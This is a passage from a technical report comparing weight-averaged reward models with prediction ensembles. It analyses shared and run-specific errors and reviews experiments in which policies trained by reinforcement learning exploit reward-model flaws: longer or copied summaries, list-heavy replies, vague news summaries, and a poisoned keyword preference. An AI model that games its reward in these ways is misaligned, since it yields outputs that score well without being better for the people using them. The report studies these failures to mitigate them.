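Ramé and colleagues connect variance and bias to two ways in which test data can differ from training data. Variance grows when the inputs look unfamiliar. They prove this for very wide networks under simplifying assumptions, with the training data and starting weights fixed, so the proof concerns what this report calls run-specific error. Bias grows when the relation between inputs and correct answers changes, and averaging cannot help. In their experiments, weight averaging fails on ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured digits in which the link between colour and label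 reverses at test time.

An optimised policy can cause both problems. It may write in a style absent from the preference data, and separately fine-tuned reward models would then give its responses different scores. It may also pad its summaries, which breaks a link between length and quality that held in the training data. All the members learned that link, so their average would still reward the padding.

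### Do close weights imply shared errors?

Members must be close to be averaged, but closeness limits the gain because close members tend to make the same errors. Suppose that, near the members, moving the weights by one unit changes the score by at most G points. Every member's score then lies within GΔ of the averaged network's score, where Δ is the distance from the averaged weights to the farthest member. By Krogh and Vedelsby's result, an ensemble that averages the members' scores can reduce their mean squared error by at most G²Δ². If all the scores lie within 0.1 of the averaged network's score, the gain is at most 0.01. The weight average can exceed this limit only to the extent that its scores differ from the ensemble's, and closeness keeps that difference small too.

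But we can infer little about the remaining error from a limit on the gain, because similar members may all be nearly right or all be badly wrong. If two members have only run-specific errors, each with a variance of 0.01, averaging them lowers the expected squared error from 0.01 to 0.005. If they also have a base-shared error with a variance of 1, averaging lowers the total from 1.01 to 1.005. The gain and the difference between the members are the same in both cases, but the correlation between their errors is 0 in the first case and 0.99 in the second.

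The limit may also be loose, because G depends on the response. A small change in the weights that hardly affects the scores of ordinary summaries could considerably change the score of an unusual one. Ramé and colleagues mention a known form of this problem, underspecification, where models with similar accuracy on familiar data behave differently on unfamiliar data. Reward models that look interchangeable on held-out pairs could therefore disagree usefully on an optimised policy's responses.

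So the geometry alone cannot determine how much a weight-averaged reward model gains. The argument also requires that fine-tunes of one base model share a large error, which can be established only by measuring how often reward models agree when they are wrong.

### From squared error to ranking

Squared error is measured against a true score, but a reward model's scores have no natural zero. If every member scores all responses to a prompt three points too high, the squared error is 9 and the members' errors are perfectly correlated, yet the ranking does not change. Applying the decomposition to margins, the differences between two responses' scores, removes this problem because any error the two responses share cancels. The same formulas hold because an ensemble's margin is the mean of its members' margins.

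The squared-error result has an exact counterpart for the Bradley-Terry loss, which is a cross-entropy loss. Wood and colleagues show that, for cross-entropy losses, an ensemble's loss equals its members' mean loss minus a measure of their disagreement that does not depend on the label. This holds if the ensemble combines its members' probabilities by a normalised geometric mean, as averaging reward model scores does. A prediction ensemble's loss is therefore never higher than its members' mean loss.

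Averaging can reduce ranking accuracy even when it lowers the loss. Suppose three members give a pair margins of 0.2, 0.2 and −1, where a positive margin is correct. Two of the three rank the pair correctly, but the mean margin is −0.2, so the ensemble ranks it incorrectly. The ensemble's Bradley-Terry loss is still only 0.80, compared with a mean of 0.84 for the members. If the label were reversed, two of the three members would be wrong and the ensemble would be right. The members disagree by the same amount in both cases, but averaging reduces accuracy in the first and improves it in the second. Wood and colleagues prove more generally that the effect of diversity on classification error depends on the labels.

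Expected squared error also weights responses by how often they occur, whereas best-of-n sampling selects the response with the highest score. Suppose a reward model scores one response in a thousand five points too high. This adds only 0.025 to the mean squared error, but a sample of 1,000 responses has a 63% chance of containing at least one such response, which the model is then likely to pick. Averaging the scores of five members cuts the excess to one point if only one member makes the error, but leaves it at five points if all five come from one base and share the error.

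## Do reward models from one base make the same mistakes?

Reward models that share a pretrained base make many of the same mistakes. In an experiment at Google, averaging the scores of five models fine-tuned from one base gave between a fifth and three fifths of the improvement from averaging five models with separate bases. Some mistakes appeared whatever the base, so using separate bases did not remove them.

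### Five bases, five fine-tunes of each

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The five bases of each size differed only in their random seed, which set the model's starting weights and the sample of web text it read. For each task, they fine-tuned every base five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per size. They then combined these into five-member prediction ensembles of two kinds. The members of a fine-tune ensemble all share one base, while those of a pretrain ensemble each come from a different base.

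The experiments used three tasks. In TL;DR, the policy summarises Reddit posts. In Helpfulness, it writes an assistant's next reply in a conversation, and in XSum/NLI, it summarises news articles. The reward models for TL;DR and Helpfulness were trained on preference pairs. Those for XSum/NLI were trained to predict whether one text follows from another, and they scored a summary by whether the article supports it.

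The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out pairs that resembled the training data. The largest TL;DR models ranked 71.4% of pairs correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models disagreed much more about which of many responses was best. Eisenstein and colleagues gave them 16 responses to the same prompt and counted how often two models picked the same one. Random picks would match 6% of the time.

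| Parameters | TL;DR, same base | TL;DR, different bases | Helpfulness, same base | Helpfulness, different bases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 69.5% | 44.7% | 62.0% | 40.6% |
| 770 million | 65.1% | 39.4% | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| 3 billion | 56.7% | 40.0% | 54.7% | 43.6% |

### How much of the error belongs to the base

A second measurement comes closer to showing shared mistakes, which agreement alone does not show. One reward model picks the summary it scores highest out of 64, and the other models then score that summary. At the largest model size, the picked summaries averaged 2.88 from the model that picked them, 2.63 from other fine-tunes of the same base, and 2.35 from models with other bases. Random summaries averaged 0.67 in all three cases.

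The choosing model therefore rated its pick 0.53 points higher than models from other bases did. Of those, 0.25 points were run-specific, because they disappeared when another fine-tune of the same base scored the pick. The other 0.28 points were base-shared. Common error doesn't show up in this comparison because it affects all three scores equally.

Eisenstein and colleagues stop at these averages, but the averages also give a rough estimate of B and W, the base-shared and run-specific variances. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, choosing the highest score picks up each kind of error in proportion to its variance. W/(B + W) is then about 0.25/0.53, or 47%. By the variance formulas, the same ratio is the share of a pretrain ensemble's variance reduction that a fine-tune ensemble of equal size achieves:

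W(1 − 1/M) / [(B + W)(1 − 1/M)] = W / (B + W)

The ensembles' results test this prediction. In the table below, "gain" is the improvement over a single reward model in best-of-n sampling, with n = 64 for TL;DR and n = 32 for Helpfulness. An even larger T5 reward model scored the chosen responses.

| Task and parameters | Run-specific share of the overrating | Fine-tune ensemble's gain as a share of the pretrain ensemble's |
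|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220 million | 27% | 21% |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 29% | 23% |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 47% | 45% |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 36% | 38% |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 48% | 41% |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 59% | 60% |

The match is closer than expected from such crude assumptions, and with six cases and no error bars, some of it may be luck. Still, a single split of the error into shared and run-specific parts accounts fairly well for both the overrating and the ensembles' results. The run-specific share also grows with model size in both tasks, so sharing a base may be less of a drawback in larger models. Three sizes are too few to tell how far this trend continues.

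### What sharing a base cost the ensembles

The gains look smaller as win rates. The win rate here is the share of prompts for which the larger T5 model scored the chosen response above one from the starting policy. These are the results for the reward models with 3 billion parameters:

| Task | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, best of 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
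| Helpfulness, best of 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

On TL;DR, the fine-tune ensemble, whose members share a base, gained 2.0 points, while the pretrain ensemble gained 4.7. On Helpfulness, they gained 2.6 and 3.7 points, so sharing a base reduced the gain by only 1.1 points.

The larger T5 model was trained on the same preference data as the models it evaluated, so it may have shared their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with PaLM-2-Large, a general language model that had not been trained on those data. It also preferred the pretrain ensemble's choices on TL;DR, and the difference was statistically significant. On Helpfulness, the difference between the two kinds of ensemble was not significant. Single models did significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks.

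Reinforcement learning puts more pressure on a reward model, and with small reward models the choice of base mattered a great deal. On Helpfulness with 220 million parameters, the evaluator's score for a policy trained against a single model fell from 1.43 to 1.03 when the KL penalty was halved, and to −0.35 when it was halved again. With a fine-tune ensemble that averaged its members' scores, the policy's score stayed at 1.50 after the first halving and fell to 0.04 after the second. With a pretrain ensemble, it rose from 1.51 to 1.75 and then fell to 1.22.

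At 3 billion parameters, much of this difference disappeared. Under the weakest penalty on TL;DR, the scores were 1.73 for a single model, 2.36 for the fine-tune ensemble and 2.37 for the pretrain ensemble. Policies trained with the same penalty may have moved different distances from the starting policy, but these scores still weaken the case for pretraining several base models at that size. On the news summaries, ensembles of either kind helped little. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that every reward model there favored the same simple strategy of writing very short summaries.

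These results are only indirect evidence about WARM, because the T5 models are old and small by current standards and all the ensembles averaged scores, not weights. The fine-tunes also differed only in their seeds, whereas the more varied WARM runs may have had a larger run-specific share of error. A pretrain ensemble has no usable weight average. If a weight average of fine-tunes does behave like a fine-tune ensemble, the 2.7-point gap between the two ensembles on TL;DR is part of what is lost by using a weight average to reduce scoring compute.

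### Mistakes that separate bases did not remove

Even the pretrain ensembles left some reward hacking in place when Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against the 770-million-parameter reward models. On Helpfulness, about half of the policy's replies became lists, compared with about 8% of the replies in the preference data. This happened with a pretrain ensemble and with each of three of its members alone. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest stretch of text they shared with the original post. News summaries grew shorter, and fewer of their words were numbers. The reward for factual accuracy may have had this effect because vague summaries are harder to contradict.

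Length and copying can be traced to the labels. The preferred Reddit summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones and copied slightly more, and reinforcement learning greatly exaggerated both tendencies. The lists are harder to explain, because they were about as common in rejected replies as in preferred ones. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles detect uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad responses, but that far from the training data all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

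This is good evidence of shared mistakes, but all five bases had the same architecture and learned from the same web corpus, so the experiment can't distinguish mistakes caused by the preference data from mistakes any T5 model would make. Reward models built on bases from different developers might score lists differently.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives some reason to expect reward models from one base to make the same mistakes. It measured how often two language models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In its largest dataset, with 349 models and 12,032 answers from each, sharing a developer was associated with a rate 6.6 percentage points higher, and sharing an architecture with a rate 7.6 points higher. But more accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers. If reward models follow the same pattern, using several strong bases may add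 less variety than expected. The comparison is loose because the models in this study answered questions rather than scoring responses.

For evaluators that do score responses, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) estimated how many independent evaluators an ensemble is equivalent to, given the correlation between its members' errors. Four evaluators, from a pool of five models in three families, were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.56. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the true quality of a response was unknown and another evaluator's scores were used instead. Any noise in those scores looks like an error that all the members share. The ensembles did not allow a comparison between evaluators from one family and evaluators from several.

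A second test in the same paper used school mathematics problems, where answers can be checked. All five evaluators together picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than one evaluator did on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points. The language model writing the answers was weak, with only 3% of them correct, so the result is limited evidence about stronger language models. Still, it suggests that even a mixed group of evaluators can do much worse than it would if its members' errors were independent.

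### Disagreement as a warning sign

Shared errors also make disagreement between members less useful as a warning that a response has the wrong score.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, ran into this difficulty before anyone had compared pretrain and fine-tune ensembles of reward models. They fine-tuned every member of their ensemble from the same small language model in DeepMind's Gopher family, giving each its own random head and its own random half of the preference pairs. They then used the ensemble to choose which summaries people should compare. From every 16 candidate pairs, they took the one on which the members disagreed most, until they had 4,096 pairs. Reward models trained on these pairs were no more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen pairs.

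To find out why, they replaced the human labels with labels from a reward model trained on the full dataset. This gave them the correct probability for every pair, so they could measure the ensemble's error exactly. Disagreement predicted that error poorly. The rank correlation between the two was 0.25 with three members, and the highest was 0.36, with 42 members.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they came from one base. They tested only summarisation and never varied the base, so their results can't confirm this. The T5 experiment supports their suspicion, because models from other bases were more likely to mark down a response that one model had overrated. The correlation of 0.36 is also low because disagreement estimates the typical size of the run-specific error, while the actual error on any one pair is partly chance. The low correlation therefore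 doesn't mean that the remaining error comes from the base.

A more recent ensemble seems at first to show the opposite. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) trained ten reward models on Gemma-2B-IT, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. All ten had the same data and settings, and according to the paper's appendix, training changed only their scoring heads and left the base frozen. Yet they gave clearly different scores to the same answer about who created Superman.

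That example is weaker evidence than it seems, because reward model scores have no fixed zero point. The ten models could rank every pair of responses identically and still give one response ten different scores.

Banerjee and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, 80 times with the usual penalty for leaving the starting policy and 80 times with that penalty scaled in proportion to the variance of the ten scores. A larger reward model rated 29% of the first set of runs below the starting policy, compared with 5% of the second, while the average result hardly changed. The members' disagreement may therefore carry some useful information even when they share a frozen base. But multiplying the penalty by the variance also changes its overall strength, which could explain part of the improvement.

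### Connected models and shared shortcuts

Weight averaging requires members that share a basin, which is stricter than sharing a base. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied this difference in text classifiers fine-tuned from BERT, an earlier Google language model. They examined 100 classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another (the MNLI dataset), 100 that judge whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP) and 48 that judge whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). Within each task, the classifiers started from the same BERT and differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the data and, for MNLI and QQP, the starting weights of the head.

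Unlike Neyshabur and colleagues, who studied image classifiers, Juneja and colleagues found clear barriers between some models fine-tuned from the same base. For each pair of classifiers in a task, they recorded the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between the two, then grouped the classifiers separated only by low barriers. On MNLI, 12 of the 100 classifiers formed a separate group.

Both MNLI groups did about equally well on ordinary test pairs, with average accuracies of 84.4% and 83.9%. They differed on pairs designed to expose a shortcut, assuming that one sentence follows from another whenever the two use the same words. "The dog was scared by the cat" does not follow from "The dog scared the cat", but a classifier that ignores word order can't distinguish the two. On such pairs the larger group averaged 30.1% and the smaller group 9.6%. But classifiers that resisted a different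 shortcut, based on grammatical structure, tended to belong to the smaller group. Combining predictions from both groups in an ensemble could therefore correct some of each group's mistakes, but the barrier between the groups makes averaging their weights a bad idea.

This is the clearest sign that connected models share shortcuts, but it comes mainly from one task. On QQP, the two groups had similar F1 scores on the corresponding test, at 43.6 and 42.4 out of 100. On CoLA, only one classifier was separate from the other 47, and it did better on unfamiliar kinds of sentences. Connected classifiers also differed considerably from each other. Within the larger MNLI group, accuracy on the word-overlap pairs had a standard deviation of 11 points.

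Averaging could even weaken a shared shortcut. When Juneja and colleagues mixed the weights of the classifiers that relied most on word overlap, the mixtures had clearly lower loss on the word-overlap pairs than the original classifiers, but not reliably higher accuracy. Averaging more than two classifiers may work less well, because they found a small barrier in the middle of the triangle between three classifiers from the same group.

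The separate groups may be partly due to how BERT was pretrained. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but longer pretraining, relied less on the word-overlap shortcut and produced no clear groups on MNLI, although the barriers between its fine-tunes were about as high as those between BERT's. These experiments didn't include reward models, so they don't show how often reward models from one base end up in separate basins.

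When Juneja and colleagues trained the head first (linear probing) and then the whole network, as WARM does, the barriers between MNLI classifiers became much lower and the separate groups almost disappeared. They warn that the resulting models are more alike, which limits what an ensemble of them can gain. Linear probing may therefore make reward models safer to average partly by removing differences that averaging could have benefited from.

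## What happened when reward models were averaged in practice?

In the experiments that introduced WARM, Ramé and colleagues found that averaging the weights of several reward models hardly changed how well they ranked ordinary pairs of summaries, but policies trained against the average were clearly better. These results are good evidence that an average beats a single reward model, though much weaker evidence that it beats a prediction ensemble, because none of the ensembles had more than two members. Few other groups seem to have tested the method since, and in one of those tests it performed worse than an alternative.

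### Less than one point of accuracy

Versions of GPT-3 wrote the summaries of Reddit posts used to train the reward models. To label the better summary in each pair, Ramé and colleagues prompted PaLM-L, a larger Google model, to reason step by step before choosing. They showed it each pair in both orders so that order would not determine its choice. The summaries in the 92,000 out-of-distribution test pairs were sampled at high temperature from PaLM-XS policies. Some of these policies had only been pretrained, some had also been fine-tuned with supervision, and some had been trained with reinforcement learning.

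Averaging improved accuracy in all four pairwise tests of connectivity. All the accuracies fell between about 75.8% and 76.5%, however, so no gain can be much larger than 0.7 points, or about 640 of the 92,000 preference pairs. Ramé and colleagues report the clearest gains for the more varied pairs of models, as the variance formula predicts.

The effect stayed about the same size when more models were averaged. Ramé and colleagues averaged up to ten reward models, adding them in several different orders, and the accuracies stayed between about 75.2% and 76.8%. A single reward model built on the larger PaLM-XS reached 80.1% on the same pairs. Using a bigger network improved accuracy several times more than averaging did, though it also takes more compute to run.

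### Much better policies

For best-of-n sampling, a PaLM-based policy generated 8 summaries for each of 15,000 posts, and a T5-based policy generated 1,000 for each of 1,000 posts. PaLM-L then judged the summaries that each reward model selected. Those selected by a weight-averaged reward model beat randomly selected ones in up to 92.5% of cases.

Much of that figure comes from having many summaries to choose from, since the single reward models also beat random choice. Comparing the reward models with one another is a better test of averaging. Every alternative won less than half the time against the summaries picked by the six-member average. But in the T5 experiment with clean labels, each alternative still won roughly 38% of the time or more, so the average's advantage was moderate.

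The difference was larger in reinforcement learning, where the policies moved up to about 1,000 units of KL divergence from their starting point, compared with 5.9 for best-of-1,000. Ramé and colleagues tracked the policies' quality using the PaLM-XS reward model as a control, and its scores first rose and then collapsed. Averaging six reward models instead of two raised the peak and delayed the collapse. After 3,500 steps, the policy trained against the six-member average beat the starting policy in 99.8% of cases.

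The same policy won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained for 3,000 steps using the best single reward model. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because the same judge also chose the training step at which WARM did best. The advantage doesn't depend on that choice, since even policies trained using averages of two reward models beat the single-model policy over a wide range of training steps.

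A later collapse could mean only that the policy was learning more slowly. Ramé and colleagues therefore also plotted the control score against KL divergence from the initial policy, and averages of more reward models still scored higher at the same divergence.

The KL penalty is another possible confounder. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) continued training a small policy on the same summarisation task without changing the reward model, but measured the penalty from a more recent version of the policy. The policy's win rate rose from 59.6% to 67.5% in a single run.

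Ramé and colleagues tried three KL penalty strengths and found that WARM worked best with a weaker penalty than the single reward model did. WARM's best policies also had a higher KL divergence from the initial policy. Averaging could have made a weaker penalty work best just by shrinking the scores, but shrinking alone would have left the best policy at the same KL divergence as with the single reward model.

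A reward model that ranks at most 0.7% more pairs correctly can train a policy that wins nearly four comparisons in five. This is possible because accuracy, like squared error, gives little weight to the rare responses that a reward model overrates most, while optimisation pushes the policy towards those responses. If two members overrate different responses, averaging lowers both scores but leaves most rankings unchanged.

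Eisenstein and colleagues had earlier found that their T5 reward models often preferred different responses despite having nearly the same accuracy. In the WARM experiments, the second most accurate member picked better T5 summaries than the most accurate one. A team that chooses a single reward model by its accuracy can easily choose the wrong one, and averaging reduces that risk.

### Why ten members did not beat six

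Going from six members to ten delayed reward hacking further but did not raise the peak. Ramé and colleagues suspect this was because they added the most accurate members first, so the last four were the weakest.

This is plausible, but the variance formula suggests that there was little left to gain. If all members are equally good, averaging six removes five sixths of the run-specific variance and averaging ten removes nine tenths, so the extra four members remove only another 7% of it. They don't reduce base-shared or common error, which may limit the peak. Training policies against the average of six randomly chosen members, and against the average of all ten, would help separate the two explanations. Ramé and colleagues tried random orders but report only the resulting accuracies.

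### The missing ensemble

The prediction ensembles had only two members, so the fair comparison is with the weight average of the same two models. The average picked better summaries in best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning, the policy trained with the average reached clearly higher control scores, while the policy trained with the ensemble began reward hacking early.

This is surprising because the two methods had almost the same accuracy on the test pairs. Smaller scores from the averaged model can't fully explain the difference, since best-of-n doesn't depend on the size of the scores. Ramé and colleagues attribute it to an effect that is easiest to see when some training labels are wrong. But the comparison used few reward models, and the paper does not mention repeating any reinforcement learning run with another seed.

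The paper reports that WARM with six members beats an ensemble of two, so the result combines the effect of averaging weights with the effect of having three times as many members. A larger ensemble should have done better, because averaging the scores of two members leaves half of the run-specific variance, while averaging six leaves a sixth. How a six-member weight average compares with a six-member ensemble remains open.

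Scoring about a million outputs during reinforcement learning would have taken the larger ensemble six million forward passes, which is a good reason for leaving it out of that experiment. Compute is a less convincing reason for leaving it out of the accuracy tests, because Ramé and colleagues had to run all ten members on the 92,000 pairs anyway to rank them. Averaging those scores would have given the accuracy of any ensemble of up to ten members with almost no extra compute.

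### Choosing the members on the test set

Ramé and colleagues ranked the members on the same out-of-distribution pairs they used to report accuracy, so some members may have ranked highly partly by luck. With a sampling error of about 0.14 points, the best of ten equally accurate reward models would appear up to about 0.2 points better than it is, which is a noticeable part of a 0.7-point range.

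But this kind of luck can't explain why the averages beat the best single member, which came first in the same ranking and so probably benefited at least as much. The ten-member average involved no selection, and it still delayed reward hacking.

A more practical concern is that the ranking used information about the responses the reward models would later score. PaLM-XS policies generated the test summaries, and the policies in the reinforcement learning experiments were also PaLM-XS models. Choosing members this way requires labelled pairs of that kind, and a team that had 92,000 of them might prefer to use them for training.

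### A judge that made the labels

PaLM-L labelled the training pairs and also judged the comparisons used to calculate win rates. If it overrates long summaries, the reward models learn to do the same, the policy writes longer summaries, and PaLM-L rates those summaries higher. The win rates therefore measure how well a policy matches PaLM-L's preferences, and they can't reveal errors in its labels. Ramé and colleagues expect the average to rely mainly on length if every member does. They also acknowledge that human judgments would have been the ideal test and that they used a language model because it was cheaper.

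The control reward model provides a partly independent check. It is larger than the members and was pretrained separately, so it is less likely to share the errors of their base model. It detected reward hacking, and it also scored the policies trained against averages higher. But it probably learned from the same labels, so errors in them would affect it too.

In a further experiment, Ramé and colleagues removed the gap between the labels and the standard by having the control model label the training pairs, following the "gold" reward model design of Gao and colleagues. The control's scores were then correct by definition. In best-of-n sampling from the T5 policy, the averages again did better than the single members and the two-member ensemble. So averaging helps when the labels match the standard exactly, at least in best-of-n. No experiment in the paper shows that people would prefer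 the resulting summaries, although it cites earlier work in which this labelling method agreed with people about as well as people agree with one another.

### Later tests by other groups

*UMM-RM* includes the most detailed later comparison. It trained reward models based on TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter language model, on human preferences between answers to general instructions. Its version of WARM averaged the weights of three reward models trained with different learning rates, while the prediction ensembles had four members trained with different random seeds. A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same preferences scored the policies during 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

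The two larger versions of the paper's own method generally scored higher than WARM. This comparison appears only in training curves, and the tables of accuracy, win rates and resource use omit WARM. The paper claims that the smallest version outperformed the prediction ensembles but doesn't mention WARM, which may have done about as well as that version.

The winning method also averages weights. It starts from a language model that has been through supervised fine-tuning, copies some of its layers into eight "experts", trains the copies together on the preference data inside one network, and then merges their weights. One expert is always active and receives three quarters of the total weight when they are merged. WARM therefore lost to another way of producing members that can be averaged, so the result is only weak evidence against averaging itself.

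The test also put WARM at a disadvantage. It used three members, whereas Ramé and colleagues used six in their main comparison, and the paper doesn't mention the shared, linear-probed head that helps keep members compatible. TinyLlama also makes a poor reward model. A single TinyLlama reward model ranked only 44.6% of a separate set of helpfulness preference pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing.

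*UMM-RM* also compares merged and unmerged members, though its members are experts inside one network. With six experts active at a time during training, the merged model brought the policy to a higher peak in quality, followed by a decline. With the unmerged model, the policy's quality generally kept rising throughout training. With four active experts, the merged model improved the policy sooner, and quality then held fairly steady. Merging may therefore reduce protection somewhat during long training, but two configurations on one small model are too few to establish a pattern.

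The savings in computation are easier to confirm. Scoring a batch of 32 responses took 382 milliseconds with a single TinyLlama reward model and 1,544 milliseconds with an ensemble of four, or 4.04 times as long. A weight-averaged model should take no longer than the single model.

Other papers include WARM as one baseline among several. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), for example, compared a different remedy for reward hacking with an average of six reward models and with prediction ensembles of five. Such comparisons need careful reading, because researchers have more reason to tune the method they propose than the baselines. Google's use of an improved version of WARM in Gemma 3 shows that one large developer found the method worth adopting, but it doesn't show how much averaging contributed.

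In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested weight averaging on an error that every member should share. They trained a language model so that, on certain prompts, its better answers tended to contain the word "AI" and its worse answers did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by quality, and the resulting preference pairs favoured the keyword. In 41% of pairs only the preferred answer contained it, while in 0.1% only the rejected answer did. Reinforcement learning against an ordinary reward model raised the share of answers with the keyword from 19% to 100%. They tried weight averaging and other remedies, but none fully solved the problem without making the answers worse.

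This result agrees with the error formulas. All members learn from the same pairs, in which the keyword and quality are hard to tell apart, so the preference for the keyword is an error common to all of them. Members from additional fine-tuning runs would have the same preference, and members trained from separate base models probably would too.

Ackermann and colleagues identify another error that averaging can't be expected to remove. A reward model usually cannot represent human judgment exactly, so the best fit depends on which responses are in the training data. Even a model trained on unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's responses can be wrong about a later policy's responses. With that much data, all members built on the same base model would presumably learn much the same fit, so averaging them would change little.

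Their remedy is to retrain the reward model during reinforcement learning, giving more weight to old comparisons that resemble the current policy's responses. With a 1-billion-parameter policy, this raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%. They cite WARM but don't include it in their main experiments, so these results don't show which method works better on the task they share or whether the two would work well together.

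It is also unclear which measurements could show that averaging has removed a bias. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove that scores on a fixed set of test responses can't distinguish a remedy that removes a bias from one that replaces it with another. In one of their experiments, a penalty on length made a language model's answers shorter, as intended, but also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. None of the 30 published remedies they examined had enough evidence to rule out such a substitution.

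The proof concerns remedies aimed at one particular bias, and WARM isn't aimed at any particular bias, but the warning still applies to accuracy on the 92,000 pairs. Ramé and colleagues also judged the summaries their trained policies wrote, but only by overall measures of quality. They don't report how long the summaries became or how much text was copied from the posts, although both roughly doubled in the summarisation policies that Eisenstein and colleagues trained.

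## Why might a weight average resist noisy labels better than an ensemble?

Ramé and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some of their training data, and they propose an explanation for the results. Reward models trained on the same wrong labels may memorise them in different ways, and averaging the models' weights reduces the effect of what only a few of them learned by more than averaging their scores does. By the same reasoning, weight averaging does not weaken a shortcut that every model has learned. It should therefore protect against random labelling mistakes, but not against preferences that annotators share.

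### Swapping a quarter of the labels

In the experiment with a quarter of the training labels swapped, Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned two reward models with identical settings but different data orders. They compared the models' weight average with their prediction ensemble at every mixing coefficient. On the swapped pairs, accuracy means agreement with the wrong label, so lower is better.

| Pairs used for the comparison | Range of all accuracies | Weight average compared with ensemble |
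|---|---|---|
| Training pairs with swapped labels | about 45–49% | clearly lower |
| Training pairs with correct labels | about 89–90% | slightly lower |
| Validation pairs like the training data | about 77–78% | equal or slightly higher |
| Out-of-distribution pairs | about 71–72% | higher |

Each range covers both members and both ways of combining them, so the two methods can't differ by much more than four points on the swapped pairs or one point on the others. In further tests with other pairs of reward models, the weight average scored from about six points below the ensemble to two points above it. Ramé and colleagues call the weight average "far better" on out-of-distribution pairs, which is a strong phrase for a gain of at most one or two points. Swapping the labels had lowered accuracy on those pairs by about five points, and averaging two members recovered only a small part of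 the loss.

The weight average also kept most of what its members had memorised. A reward model that had memorised nothing would agree with a swapped label only when it misjudged the pair, which happens on about 23% of validation pairs. These models agreed with 45–49% of the swapped labels, more than 20 points higher, and averaging their weights reduced that agreement by only a few points.

The slightly lower accuracy on correctly labelled training pairs fits the same explanation, because a reward model memorises some correct labels too. But any method that fits the training data less closely could produce this pattern, including stopping training earlier. Ramé and colleagues compared weight averaging with ensembles, so their results don't show whether weight averaging resists noise better than these methods, which need less compute.

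### Choosing and training policies with noisy reward models

The benefit was easier to see when the reward models chose among many summaries. For best-of-n sampling, Ramé and colleagues measured how much higher the larger control reward model scored each method's choices than those of the best single member. With the original labels, the gain from weight averaging reached roughly 0.14 for the best of 8 PaLM summaries and 0.35 for the best of 1,000 T5 summaries. With swapped labels, it reached roughly 0.25 and 0.6. The judge's win rates on the T5 summaries also shifted toward the six-member average when labels were swapped. The weakest alternative won about 38% of comparisons against it with the original labels and about 30% with swapped ones.

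In reinforcement learning with swapped labels, policies trained against weight averages again reached higher control scores than policies trained against single members or the two-member ensemble. Averaging six members worked better than averaging two. Scores were still much lower than with the original labels. With the same KL penalty, the highest were about 10 with the original labels and about 7 with swapped ones, although the runs with the original labels were also longer.

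Ordinary variance reduction probably explains some of the larger benefit. Wrong labels give each run more accidental patterns to learn, so the members differ more and any kind of averaging should help more. But with swapped labels, as with the original ones, the weight average of two members beat the ensemble of the same two.

Wrong labels can't explain the weight average's advantage in the best-of-n test where the control model supplied all the labels. If the same mechanism produced that advantage, it must also suppress accidental patterns that reward models pick up from correct labels.

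### Why a rarely learned feature loses weight twice

Ramé and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified network, which they adapted from Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*. The network classifies inputs into two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Each input consists of several features, and feature j appears as a vector x_j that is nearly equal to y·z_j, where z_j is a fixed direction. Each training run either learns a feature completely or ignores it. Let s_ij be 1 if run i learned feature j, and 0 otherwise. The network's body adds up the features it has learned, and its head looks for the same ones:

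body: f_i(x) = Σ_j s_ij x_j

head: h_i = Σ_j s_ij z_j

Lin and colleagues proved that this is the best head for such a body, given unlimited training data and little noise in the inputs. The score is the product of the head and the body's output. If different features point in perpendicular directions, the products of different features vanish, which leaves

r_i(x) = Σ_j s_ij² (z_j · x_j) = Σ_j s_ij (z_j · x_j)

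The square disappears because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. Now let p_j be the probability that a run learns feature j. A prediction ensemble averages the finished scores, so with many members the switch s_ij becomes its mean, p_j:

r_ens(x) ≈ Σ_j p_j (z_j · x_j)

A weight average combines the bodies and the heads separately. Feature j has strength p_j in the averaged body and p_j again in the averaged head, and the score multiplies the two:

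r_avg(x) ≈ Σ_j p_j² (z_j · x_j)

When some members have not learned a feature, averaging the weights dilutes it twice, once in the body of the network and again in the head. In an ensemble, a member that has learned the feature still uses it at full strength in both.

The derivation assumes that feature j sits in the same place in every member, which depends on their shared pretrained base. If the positions differed, averaging the weights could erase even a feature that every member had learned, as happened with networks A and B.

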